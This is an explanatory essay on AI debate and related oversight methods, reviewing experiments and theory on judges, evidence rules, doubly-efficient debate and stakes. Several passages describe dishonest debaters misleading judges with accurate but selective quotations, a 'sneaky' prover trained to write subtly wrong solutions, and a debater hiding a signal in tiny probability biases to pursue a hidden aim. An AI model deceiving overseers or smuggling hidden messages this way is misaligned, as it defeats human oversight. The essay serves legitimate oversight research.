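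These comparisons don't show what the quotations contributed, because consultants could use them too. In a separate test, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debate with arguments alone, with quotations alone, and with both. The judge, also GPT-4-Turbo, was most accurate with quotations alone, much less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The debaters' own prose therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers still kept the prose in their main experiments because it is easier for people to follow and closer to how debate would be used in practice.

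This is good evidence that verified quotations help an AI judge. People seem to value them too. Of the sixteen human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Verified quotations help because, if the judge cannot see the story and the debaters cannot prove what is in it, a dishonest debater can invent another story in which his answer is correct.

However, the test varied whether debaters could quote, not how harshly the judge treated unquoted claims. Some AI judges didn't follow the instruction they were given, and believed quotations that the program had marked as unverified. Human judges probably didn't apply a strict evidence rule either. In the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, human consultants used 402 characters of new quotation per round, while the two debaters together used only 362. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge has little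 reason to believe a consultant's unquoted claims, but can give some credit to a debater's claim if the opponent fails to refute it. If so, the judges combined a demand for evidence with the older default that a claim is true unless refuted. This is one reason they needed to see only 3.5% of the average story.

### What a certified quotation leaves open

One of the published debates asks why Pashkov, a Russian agent in a spy story called "The Cool War", sold small arms to a group of Cubans. The dishonest debater said Pashkov wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave this answer a 70% chance of being correct.

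The quotation is accurate, but Pashkov was setting the Cubans up. The honest debater quoted a later passage in which Pashkov takes an ammunition invoice from them and leaves it in a stolen car. By the end of the third round, the judge gave the wrong answer only a 1% chance. She noted that the honest debater's quotations came later in the story and that his opponent had not contested them. In a consultancy on the same question, a judge who heard only the case for the wrong answer did not reach the correct one.

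The yellow highlighting shows only that the words are in the story. The judge must still decide whether they bear on the question, whether the character means them, whether another passage changes their meaning, and whether the debater's conclusion follows. Khan and colleagues' matching program has the same limits. If a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed that Anna was the thief," a debater who quotes "Anna was the thief" will get a verified mark. Because the program ignores punctuation, a debater could also present a question as a statement. An opponent who has read the story can reply with the full sentence, but a judge facing a consultant would have to think to ask for it.

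The choice of which evidence to present caused many of the mistakes in both experiments. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts in the 2023 experiment, and 74% in the later one, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal a key passage. Debate largely removes this problem because the opponent can supply the passage, but only if he finds it and sees its importance. Poor use of evidence by the honest debater contributed to 46% of the wrong debate verdicts in the 2023 experiment and 67% in the later one. A penalty for unsupported claims would not have applied to the dishonest side in such debates if it had backed each claim with a genuine quotation.

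### Leaving the judge at 50–50

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a December 2023 talk about work in progress at New York University and Anthropic, Samuel Bowman described a stricter rule. Debaters should support any contingent factual claim, one about how the world happens to be, with evidence suited to the task, such as a link to a paper or code the judge can run.

The judge should then favour an answer with high confidence only if she has a fully satisfactory case for it. She may think one debater was clearer, more cooperative and answered every objection, and still report 50–50 because that debater's case is incomplete. Bowman was willing to leave many debates undecided as long as the judge was right when she did decide.

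Under this rule, a missing proof doesn't make the opposing claim true, which avoids one problem with counting unproved claims as false. Since the debaters' rewards follow the judge's confidence, neither should gain anything from a 50–50 verdict. An obfuscated argument cannot win if the judge recognizes that it is incomplete, but it can still force a draw. A debate can also end in a draw when nobody can prove the true answer. An honest debater who knows which water jet travels farther but cannot show why would earn nothing, just like an opponent defending the wrong jet.

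Michael and colleagues mention a similar fallback, in which the judge decides only when one side has given positive proof. They note that this loses some of the power of the original proposal, where the opponent's failure to refute a claim could count as evidence for it.

The rule also depends on the judge knowing when a case is complete. Human judges in the 2023 debates were right only 88% of the time when they reported at least 95% confidence. Bowman said the judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, despite months of practice and feedback. An evidence rule may reduce such errors, but a judge who mistakes well-chosen quotations for a complete case will still make them.

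### When the judge can see everything

A debater who quotes from a hidden story gives the judge information she didn't have. This is useful, but it is a different task from helping her check an argument she can already read. Debate might work much better for the first task than the second.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in the QuALITY experiments weakens when the judge can see the passage, and they infer that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence. In 2022 experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, for example, judges had 90 seconds with the passage, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. But as Michael and colleagues note, those debates also ended after one or two turns and gave the judge no chance to ask questions. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect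 of seeing the passage.

Khan and colleagues had similar trouble when they hid nothing from the judge. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten standard benchmarks. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also didn't help Claude 2, a weaker model, when it was the judge. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments. These results date from 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence about what later models can do.

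Elasky and colleagues tried again with much stronger models. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A *proposer* wrote a solution, and a *critic*, another copy of the same model, decided whether to agree with it. Both then argued for their positions. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. In the main baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. In a simpler baseline, the judge saw only the solution.

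*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a forum post rewritten in June, reports the same study with mathematics problems added. It covers eight combinations of models and subject. The post is not an independent replication, because the model pairings are the same and the code and logic scores match the preprint's to within rounding.

The main measure is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the judge's scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying incorrect ones. It penalizes a judge that approves everything. If 60% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it never identifies an incorrect solution. In the table, "solution only" is the simpler baseline, and the last column gives the change in ordinary accuracy from consultancy to debate, in percentage points.

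| Subject | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 |
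| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 |

Debate significantly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, all except the two code rows at the bottom and the weakest pairing in mathematics. Some of the gains in mathematics arose because consultancy made the judge worse. With gpt-oss, for instance, the judge did slightly better with the solution alone than with a debate about it. The gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing on code fell from 14.0 points of macro-F1 to 7.3, mainly because consultancy improved.

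In the forum discussion, a researcher who had worked on adversarial debate worried that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because consultancy judges approve more answers. Elasky replied with accuracy figures, which partly address this objection but also make some of the gains look smaller. The same commenter said the setup was more like a grader with extra assistance than adversarial debate, since the critic may agree with the proposer. Elasky accepted that it was not adversarial. The study is therefore better evidence about the value of independent criticism than about debates in which both sides are determined to win.

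Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added almost nothing. A good critic can give the judge something specific to check. Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list but starts by setting its running maximum to 0. The critic can point to the list −3, −5, for which the program wrongly returns 0, and the judge can trace this by hand. The counterexample serves the same purpose as a quotation but proves more, because a single wrong output shows that the program is incorrect.

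But a judge may not check the counterexample, in which case requiring checkable evidence does little. The preprint reports how often judges worked through a check of their own in a sample of the cases they got right. For gpt-oss-20B on code, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, as the model began to summarize the critic's claims instead of testing them. The larger Qwen pairing's judge stayed at 98% or above in both, but the sample leaves out wrong verdicts, where failures to check would do the most harm. According to the forum post, this judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which explains some of the difference. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often accepted the critic's verdict despite instructions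 to verify the solution for themselves.

### True claims with nothing to look up

An evidence rule is most likely to harm an honest debater whose answer rests on a true subclaim that he cannot support with a quotation, a link or a test. The story experiments contain a few cases close to this. When Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that their human judges got wrong, the correct answer had been difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of them. Judges got 12% of debates wrong, so these cases were about 3% of all debates. In 14% of the misjudged debates, the correct answer required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. Michael and colleagues found this second problem in only 4% of the debates their judges got wrong. These figures don't show how many similar answers won anyway, because both teams classified only the mistakes.

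The researchers had also removed many of the awkward questions in advance. Khan and colleagues kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Michael and colleagues chose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so a single quotation was less likely to be decisive, but the evidence was still somewhere in the story. A judge with access to the story could have read it in about 45 minutes. She couldn't verify the claims during the debate because she had little time and no access to the text. More reading, however, would not have helped Barnes find the flaw in the argument about the water jets.

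This may be why obfuscated arguments caused no significant trouble in the 2023 debates. The kind of argument Barnes and Christiano describe needs subclaims that neither debater can settle, and such claims are hard to find when both debaters can read the whole story. Michael and colleagues mention other differences from the physics debates, including the use of quotations and the judge's freedom to ask questions. Their result doesn't show that quotations would defeat an obfuscated argument on a harder subject.

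The code problems come closer to the difficult case. One failing input can prove a program wrong, but a successful run doesn't prove that the program works for every permitted input. If the judge counted programs as wrong until proved correct, she would reject many correct ones whose proofs are too long for her to follow. Elasky and colleagues did not use such a rule. Where debate helped in the preprint, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected correct ones at roughly the same rate. This is encouraging for honest proposers, but it shows the effect of specific objections, not of a penalty for unproved claims.

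Elasky and colleagues say the worry about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their setup, because the theory assumes one argument and one rebuttal. This isn't very convincing, since Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates with many rounds. A better explanation is that nobody trained these models to win, so they were unlikely to learn obfuscation.

Some knowledge might never satisfy an evidence rule. Michael and colleagues mention expert intuition and patterns learned from many examples. Khan and colleagues describe a related case, facts that a model absorbed in training and cannot easily cite. Bowman's talk gives the example of a chemistry question that mentions a bright yellow compound. An expert may know the colour from experience, but many papers on the compound may not mention it. Someone with a laboratory could make the compound and look, but a judge with only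 a browser might find nothing, and would then have to give the true colour no more credit than an invented one.

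## Requiring every step of a computation to be open to checking

Sometimes a debater has no source to quote because it worked out the answer itself. For example, an AI asked how many primes lie below 500,000 might run a calculation internally and report only the result, 41,538. A strict rule lets the debater find its answer this way, but gives no credit for "my calculation shows it" unless the debater sets out the steps, so that the opponent can object to any of them and the judge can examine them.

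### Writing out the whole argument

In the simplest version of this rule, which a commenter suggested to Barnes and Christiano, two debaters write out their whole arguments beforehand, and each must point to the support for any passage the other challenges. The commenter expected an honest debater to find a contradiction or an unsupported statement in any dishonest text.

This requirement would probably defeat an obfuscated argument, because Bob can challenge any claim without knowing which one is false. Such an argument normally survives because Alice can answer each doubt with another layer of subclaims, but a finished text has a last layer. She chose the claims in that layer because neither debater knows whether they are true, so she is unlikely to have any support for them. An honest argument instead ends in claims that the judge accepts on sight, such as a single addition.

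The reply in the thread said this is close to how people would run debates in practice, as long as the argument is short enough to write down. Many arguments are too long. In the prime-counting game, a range up to 2^100 takes only a hundred halvings, but a text covering every number in the range would have about 10^30 entries. A machine writing a billion entries per second would need 40 trillion years to finish it.

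This is why a written debate can settle only questions in MA, rather than all those in PSPACE, where the full argument for an answer may be exponentially longer than the question. In MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, Merlin has unlimited computing power and writes a proof, which Arthur checks in limited time with the help of coin flips. If the claim is true, some proof must convince Arthur more than two thirds of the time, and if it is false, every proof must fail more than two thirds of the time. The proof's length may grow only as a fixed power of the question's length, so a question of 100 symbols might have a proof of 100², or 10,000, lines, but not 2^100. Requiring a written argument therefore excludes questions whose full argument is too long to write out, even if the debaters could explore a single path through it.

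The loss may be smaller than it looks. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA anyway, because an honest debater can't reliably find a flaw in an argument too large for it to search. They also pointed out that with enough computing power to check every step, debate is unnecessary, because both sides could write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate a human could check every line.

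### Letting the opponent pick one step

Such a model might make mistakes, and real people are too slow to read everything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, keep the written argument but spare the judge from reading most of it. They treat a task as a program, a list of instructions that may include questions for human judgement. Alice runs the program and writes down the result of every step. Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and asks a human at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins otherwise.

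An honest Bob can always find a wrong step if the final answer is wrong. He runs the program himself and compares his results with Alice's, line by line, until he reaches the first difference. This takes him little longer than doing the task once. Alice gains nothing from having more computing power than Bob, because she has to write out every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the method doubly efficient because the honest debater and the judge both need little computation, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time.

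In this protocol, Alice gets no credit for a step she leaves out, and a step she writes down counts as true unless Bob challenges it. If she writes a false step and Bob finds it, she loses the whole debate. A true step takes her only the effort of writing it, and Bob loses if he challenges it. This rule never penalizes anyone wrongly as long as an honest argument fits on the page and human judges always agree.

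### When human judges disagree

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which each human answer is partly random, as if the judge had asked someone picked from a crowd. Alice must predict how likely a "yes" is at each step. The debate then runs as follows.

1. Alice states a probability that the next step comes out "yes", given the earlier steps that it depends on.
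2. Separate copies of Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The step comes out "yes" if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other's number is random.
3. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he stops it, the judge samples human answers to the disputed question and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's probability. Alice loses if the gap is at least 1/(4d), and wins otherwise.
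5. If Bob never stops it, the last step gives the verdict.

The judge takes r = 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up to a whole number and K measures how strongly the final answer depends on the human answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. Bob disagrees and stops the debate, so the question goes to human raters. If K is 1, d is 150 and the allowed gap is 1/600, about 0.17 percentage points. Alice wins only if the share of raters who see a clear flaw is between roughly 74.8% and 75.2%.

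To measure the share this precisely, the judge takes 192 × 150² × log 100 samples, or about 19.9 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues correctly describe the amount of human judgement as constant, in that it doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but the constant is very large. They probably didn't choose these numbers to keep the sample count low, and a computer-checked version of their proof uses different ones. Still, many of the samples are needed because the gap is so narrow. For a share near 75%, the judge needs about 600,000 answers just to bring the standard error down to a third of the gap.

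### Why the allowed gap is so narrow

If the judge tolerated larger errors, Alice could shift every prediction slightly in her favor. In a computation with T steps, errors of about 1/T at each step can add up to a large change in the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this effect by requiring the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if every human probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than K times that amount. K thus limits the argument's sensitivity, or how easily wrong subclaims could overturn its conclusion.

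The conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) compares two ways of combining people's answers. One is to take the average, which moves by one percentage point if everyone's chance of saying "yes" shifts by one point. The other is to ask whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, and here small errors in those chances can make the result badly wrong. Suppose 100 people are certain to say "no", but Alice gives each a 1% chance of saying "yes". The true chance of an odd number is zero, but Alice's predictions imply a chance of (1 − 0.98^100)/2, or about 43%.

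The formula for d adjusts for this. The allowed gap is about 1/(600K), so even if every prediction is wrong by nearly that much, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than 1/600. However, doubling K halves the gap and quadruples the number of samples. K can grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, but the method saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. Ignoring constant factors, K must be well below 1,000 for a computation of a million steps.

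The table shows how the resources needed grow. T is the number of steps in the task and l is the length of a question to a human. O(x) means at most some constant multiple of x.

| Cost | Human answers never vary | Human answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's computation | O(T log T) | O(K²T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(l log T) | O(K² + l log T) |
| Questions to humans | O(1) | O(K²) |

The debaters therefore do nearly all of the computation for a long argument. In the second column, the honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, but a judge who takes the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time. Humans answer questions only during training. After that, people would trust Alice's answer as long as Bob raised no objection.

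A strict test of predictions does not correct errors in the human answers it relies on. If 75% of raters see a flaw in a sound study, an honest Alice must predict 75%, and the rest of the computation builds on their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some of the questions. They also assume that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately, and acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems.

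The method is also subject to the limit on written arguments. Alice may devise her own plan for answering the question, but she must justify it in steps that a person with enough time could check in full. The method therefore again covers only the problems in MA, with questions to humans added. The judge doesn't have to read the full argument, but Alice still has to write it out and Bob has to check it.

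### Expertise without written steps

Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge reached by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge learned from data. A rule that credits only written steps counts only the first kind. The discussion of their post gives the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another will stay clean. The feeling may be reliable, but it doesn't come from premises that the person could write down.

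Suppose a dermatologist has examined 20,000 moles and recognizes dangerous ones 95% of the time. She can list her reasons, such as an irregular border or uneven colour, but a layperson who applies the same list might be right only 80% of the time. Her extra accuracy comes from cases she has seen and mostly forgotten. If the judge counts only the written reasons, she gets no credit for it. She is left with two bad options, giving up on the harder cases or inventing a convincing chain of reasons that played no part in her diagnosis.

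In principle, there might always be human-readable steps to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an AI's reasoning and human judgement are both computations. Under a common assumption in computer science, translating one into the other should raise the number of steps to at most a fixed power. The translation can still be far too long to write. If an AI reaches its answer in a million steps and the human version takes the square of that, Alice has to write a trillion steps, which would take her about 32 years at a thousand per second. For a skill learned in training, the human-readable version might be about as long as the entire training data.

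As a compromise, Alice could write the short version in her own terms and expand only the step that Bob disputes, but this would allow obfuscated arguments again. If 1,000 such steps each expand into 1,000 human-sized ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. However, Bob has to know which step to dispute, and Alice can fill the short version with answers that neither of them knows how to check.

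The post also describes a way to test an ability without seeing the steps behind it. Suppose Alice claims that she can tell whether a huge number has a prime factor in a given range. Bob multiplies two large primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the right answer, so he can show that she is bluffing if she gets it wrong. This would penalize false claims of skill without penalizing a real skill that Alice can't explain.

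However, Bob must be able to make test problems that look just like the real ones and whose answers he knows. For some cryptographic problems, making such tests is as hard as solving the real problems. A commenter also objected that the copy of Alice could reply "I don't know". This would count against her only if Bob could show that his problem was no harder than the original, and the response conceded that nobody knew how to formalize that.

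Another commenter was more hopeful about skills learned from examples. If an AI has learned a language from a lot of text, a lie about what a sentence means may soon contradict something else the AI says about the language. This seems plausible when an opponent can test a claim against many related ones. It helps less with the dermatologist's verdict on one unusual mole, which may have few consequences that anyone can check during the debate.

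### Training a model to give checkable solutions

A requirement to show one's steps may also make a model less accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than ones written before the training.

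The team then tried a *prover-verifier game*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. No model argues the other side, so the set-up is closer to consultancy than to debate. Before each problem, the researchers tell the prover either to be "helpful" and write a correct, convincing solution, or to be "sneaky" and write an incorrect, convincing one. After each round, they train a new verifier on a mix of solutions that includes the prover's latest, then train the prover against it. This training requires problems with known answers, which debate is meant to work without.

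The reward that worked best penalizes some correct solutions. The prover writes several solutions to the same problem, and any solution that scores no better than their average gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a helpful prover writes four correct solutions and the verifier scores them 3, 2, 1 and −2. The average is 1, so their scores relative to it are 2, 1, 0 and −3, and the rewards are 2, 1, −1 and −1. The last two solutions are penalized for being less convincing to the verifier, even though they are correct. The researchers also tried giving every correct solution from a helpful prover its verifier score as the reward, but training went worse, though they may not have found the best settings for it.

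Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were correct much more often than the original model's and about as easy to check. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler and people caught them less often, though the human test of this was a pilot with design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also made solutions easier for people to check.

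But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. If a debate rule caused a similar loss, it would discourage dishonest arguments partly by making honest answers worse.

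The result also depends on the size of the verifier. Training worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/63 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to follow. When the two had equal computing power, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were again hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, while a verifier that closely resembles the prover makes mistakes that the prover can easily predict. They could not rule out poor training settings as the cause in either case.

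Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* learns to get the right answer by any method. A *translator* then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. The table gives their results on 1,024 grade-school math test problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
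| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |

The separate translator removes almost all of the loss, because it keeps the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. This is encouraging for debate, since a debater could use hidden computation to find an answer and then build a checkable case for it. But the accuracy figures don't show that the translated solutions are easy for people to check. Kim and Lee didn't test this with people, although they observed that solutions became shorter and more structured. They also used small, old models, including a 7-billion-parameter solver from 2023. They acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

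Grade-school mathematics is also an easy case, because every problem has a short written solution. A skill like the dermatologist's may have no short explanation. Separating the solver from the translator may therefore make it easier to explain answers that have short explanations, but results from grade-school mathematics don't show whether it helps with other answers.

### Correct steps chosen for another purpose

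The earlier problems were that Alice might hide a false step or be unable to write down a true one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes another, in which a debater shows every step, passes every check and defends the right answer, but still uses the debate for her own aim. She can do this because there are usually several acceptable ways to support a correct answer. In the paper's example, Alice argues truthfully that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Her answer is still correct because the question wasn't about the cause.

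A search problem shows the same freedom more simply. Suppose a list contains several marked entries and Alice only has to find one. She can look slightly more often in the second half to signal "yes" and in the first half to signal "no". Every entry she returns is marked, so each answer is correct, but an observer can learn something about her signal from which half the entry is in.

Holland and colleagues then measure how much Alice can signal in the version of doubly-efficient debate where human answers vary. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds or subtracts a small amount Δ depending on the hidden message. They prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning against an honest Bob hardly changes. For example, if the computation should output "yes" 70% of the time, she wins between about 68.8% and 71.3% of the time.

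When K is 1, this limit on Δ is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. A bias this small can't be detected from one step, but it can be from millions. Suppose each step should be a fair coin flip and Alice shifts its probability by just under 1/2,400. After 5.76 million steps, the expected number of "yes" results is off by about 2,400, while chance variation has a standard deviation of 1,200. An observer who knows the fair probabilities then has about a 98% chance of correctly telling which way Alice shifted them.

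The signal depends on Δ²T because the shift grows in proportion to the number of steps T, while the random variation grows only as √T. Holland and colleagues' theorem has the same form, although their discussion gives ΔT. Requiring Alice to write out more steps also gives her more places to signal. The result concerns how much information the record contains. Holland and colleagues don't show that a human judge would notice the message or be persuaded by it, and they report no experiments with trained debaters. But the result does show that a correct verdict and accurate steps don't rule out a hidden aim.

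A penalty for missing steps can't punish this behaviour, since Alice omits nothing. Deducting points according to how far her predictions are from the human average may not deter her either, because, as Holland and colleagues point out, the hidden aim may be worth more to her than the points. They instead propose another kind of challenge, in which Bob claims that Alice's last N predictions lean consistently in one direction. She loses if their average error is at least 1/(4d√N). In the coin example, a window of about 256 steps is enough to expose her bias. An unbiased Alice still wins at least 3/5 of debates in which the true answer is "yes", while a biased one wins at most 1/150.

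This check makes more work for the judge, who has to examine a whole window instead of one step. Alice can also respond to a longer window by using a smaller bias over a longer computation, so the window has to grow in proportion to the number of steps to keep the signal small. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, in which the bias always points the same way. Alice could instead signal "yes" by biasing odd-numbered steps upward and even-numbered steps downward, and signal "no" by doing the reverse. Her errors would then average out to roughly zero, but an observer who knows the pattern could still read the message.

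## Charging debaters for unsupported claims and objections

The most direct way to penalize an unchecked claim is to take points from the debater who made it, through a charge or a stake. Suppose Alice says there are 41,538 primes below 500,000, and nobody checks. She loses a point under a charge but nothing under a stake, because nobody has refuted her. If the judge runs a program and confirms the figure, she loses nothing under either rule.

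A flat charge deducts as many points from a true argument as from a false one with equally many unchecked steps, such as the 1,024-leaf argument for F. Raising the charge doesn't help. If a win is worth 2,000 points and each unchecked leaf deducts two, both debaters do better to say nothing, because the deductions for arguing would exceed the value of winning.

The penalty falls more heavily on longer arguments, which helps when the truth has the shorter argument. In the debate about the water jets, the honest argument was the simpler one, so a penalty might have helped the right answer win. But when the truth needs a long explanation, as it did in the honest physics trees, a penalty favours the debater who says less.

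Length is also easy to hide. Alice can pack ten steps into one sentence, or assert F without argument, which leaves only one unverified claim. A debater who breaks a sum into halves makes three claims, while one who refuses to break it down makes only one. Penalizing only unsupported claims doesn't solve this, because splitting one usually produces two more.

A charge also changes which claims a debater makes. Suppose the charge is three points, and each claim helps the debater by making the judge more likely to side with her. Supporting a claim removes the charge but takes effort, which also loses her points.

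| Claim | Worth to the debater | Cost of supporting it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, with a line to quote | 2 | 1 | Support it and gain 1 |
| True, based on trained instinct | 2 | No support exists | Leave it out |
| False but persuasive | 5 | No support exists | State it anyway and gain 2 |

The debater drops a true claim and keeps a false one. A six-point penalty would remove the false claim, but also every true claim that is worth less than six points and takes more to support than it is worth.

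A flat charge doesn't depend on the truth, so a liar and an honest debater lose the same amount. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), a paper in mechanism design (the study of how to write rules for people who pursue their own interests), mentions research on settings where the cost of each action depends on the truth. In some of these settings, the designer can limit the search to rules under which everyone reports honestly, and finding the best rule is then generally easy. Otherwise, it tends to be computationally hard. A stake makes the cost of a claim depend on the truth, provided that the judge refutes false claims more often than true ones.

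### A stake on the argument for F

In a hypothetical example, the judge checks one of the 1,024 leaves at random. She always refutes the false leaf if she checks it, but she also wrongly refutes 1% of true leaves. A debater gains G if the judge doesn't refute the leaf, and loses s if she does.

The judge refutes an honest debater 1% of the time, so his expected payoff is

0.99G − 0.01s,

which is positive as long as s is below 99G. For the argument for F, the chance of refutation is

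1/1,024 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.01 ≈ 0.01097.

The dishonest debater therefore expects to gain about 0.98903G − 0.01097s, which turns negative once the stake s exceeds about 90.2G. If the stake is 95G, the honest debater expects to gain 0.04G and the dishonest one to lose 0.05G. A debater who stays out gets nothing, so only the honest argument is worth making, even though the judge can't tell it from the dishonest one.

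This is more than a charge can do, but it works only if the designer knows almost exactly how often the judge makes mistakes. At a stake of 95G, the honest debater loses on average if the judge wrongly refutes more than about 1.04% of true leaves. At 1.2%, he expects to lose 0.15G. If the judge is slightly more accurate than expected, with a rate of 0.9%, the dishonest debater expects to gain 0.04G. The stake deters the dishonest debater without making the honest one lose on average only when the error rate is between about 0.94% and 1.04%.

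Measuring the rate this precisely takes many checks. To distinguish 1% from 1.2% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the designer needs about 20,000 checks of leaves known to be true. Distinguishing the dishonest debater's refutation rate of 1.097% from the honest one's 1% takes about 85,000 debates. A training process that learns from wins and losses has to detect the same small difference, and one refutation cancels the gains from 95 successful debates.

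The margin is narrow because the judge's mistakes would outnumber the liar's by about ten to one over the whole argument. The table shows the effect of a more accurate judge or a shorter argument, with one false leaf in each dishonest argument.

| Leaves | True leaves wrongly refuted | Honest debater takes part if s is below | Dishonest debater stays out if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1% | 99G | 90.2G |
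| 1,024 | 0.1% | 999G | 505G |
| 32 | 1% | 99G | 23.4G |

Checking more leaves with the same judge helps less. If she checks 50 and refutes the argument when any of them looks false, the two limits become 1.53G and 1.36G. The upper limit is then only 13% above the lower one, compared with 10% when she checks a single leaf. The stake is much smaller, and about 2,200 debates are enough to distinguish the debaters, but those debates still require about 108,000 checks.

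All of this assumes that nobody can point the judge to the false leaf. If Bob can, the judge refutes Alice every time, and any positive stake deters Alice.

### Staking more on a confident claim

The stake can vary from claim to claim. Barnes and Christiano describe a scoring method in which a debater's loss depends on their stated confidence. They introduced it because rewarding the better answer on each claim encourages exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. Alice's answer will look better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time.

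Their solution was a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a debater gets the highest average score by reporting the probability she really believes. With a logarithmic score, Alice beats Bob by 0.03 bits when the claim is true, but loses to him by 7.6 bits when it is false. On average she is behind by

0.02 × 7.64 − 0.98 × 0.029 ≈ 0.12 bits.

A debater thus stakes more the more certain he claims to be. This seems fairer than a fixed stake for an honest debater with a good hunch he can't prove, since he can claim 80% confidence and risk only the stake for that level.

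Barnes and Christiano also let a debater make his answer to one question depend on the opponent's answer to an earlier one. In the argument for F, Bob knows that A and "if A then F" cannot both be true, but the judge can't tell this from his estimates if he gives each a 50% chance. Bob can instead say that A is 50% likely and that, if A is true, "if A then F" has no chance of being true. The judge then knows exactly what Bob believes about the pair, though not which claim is false.

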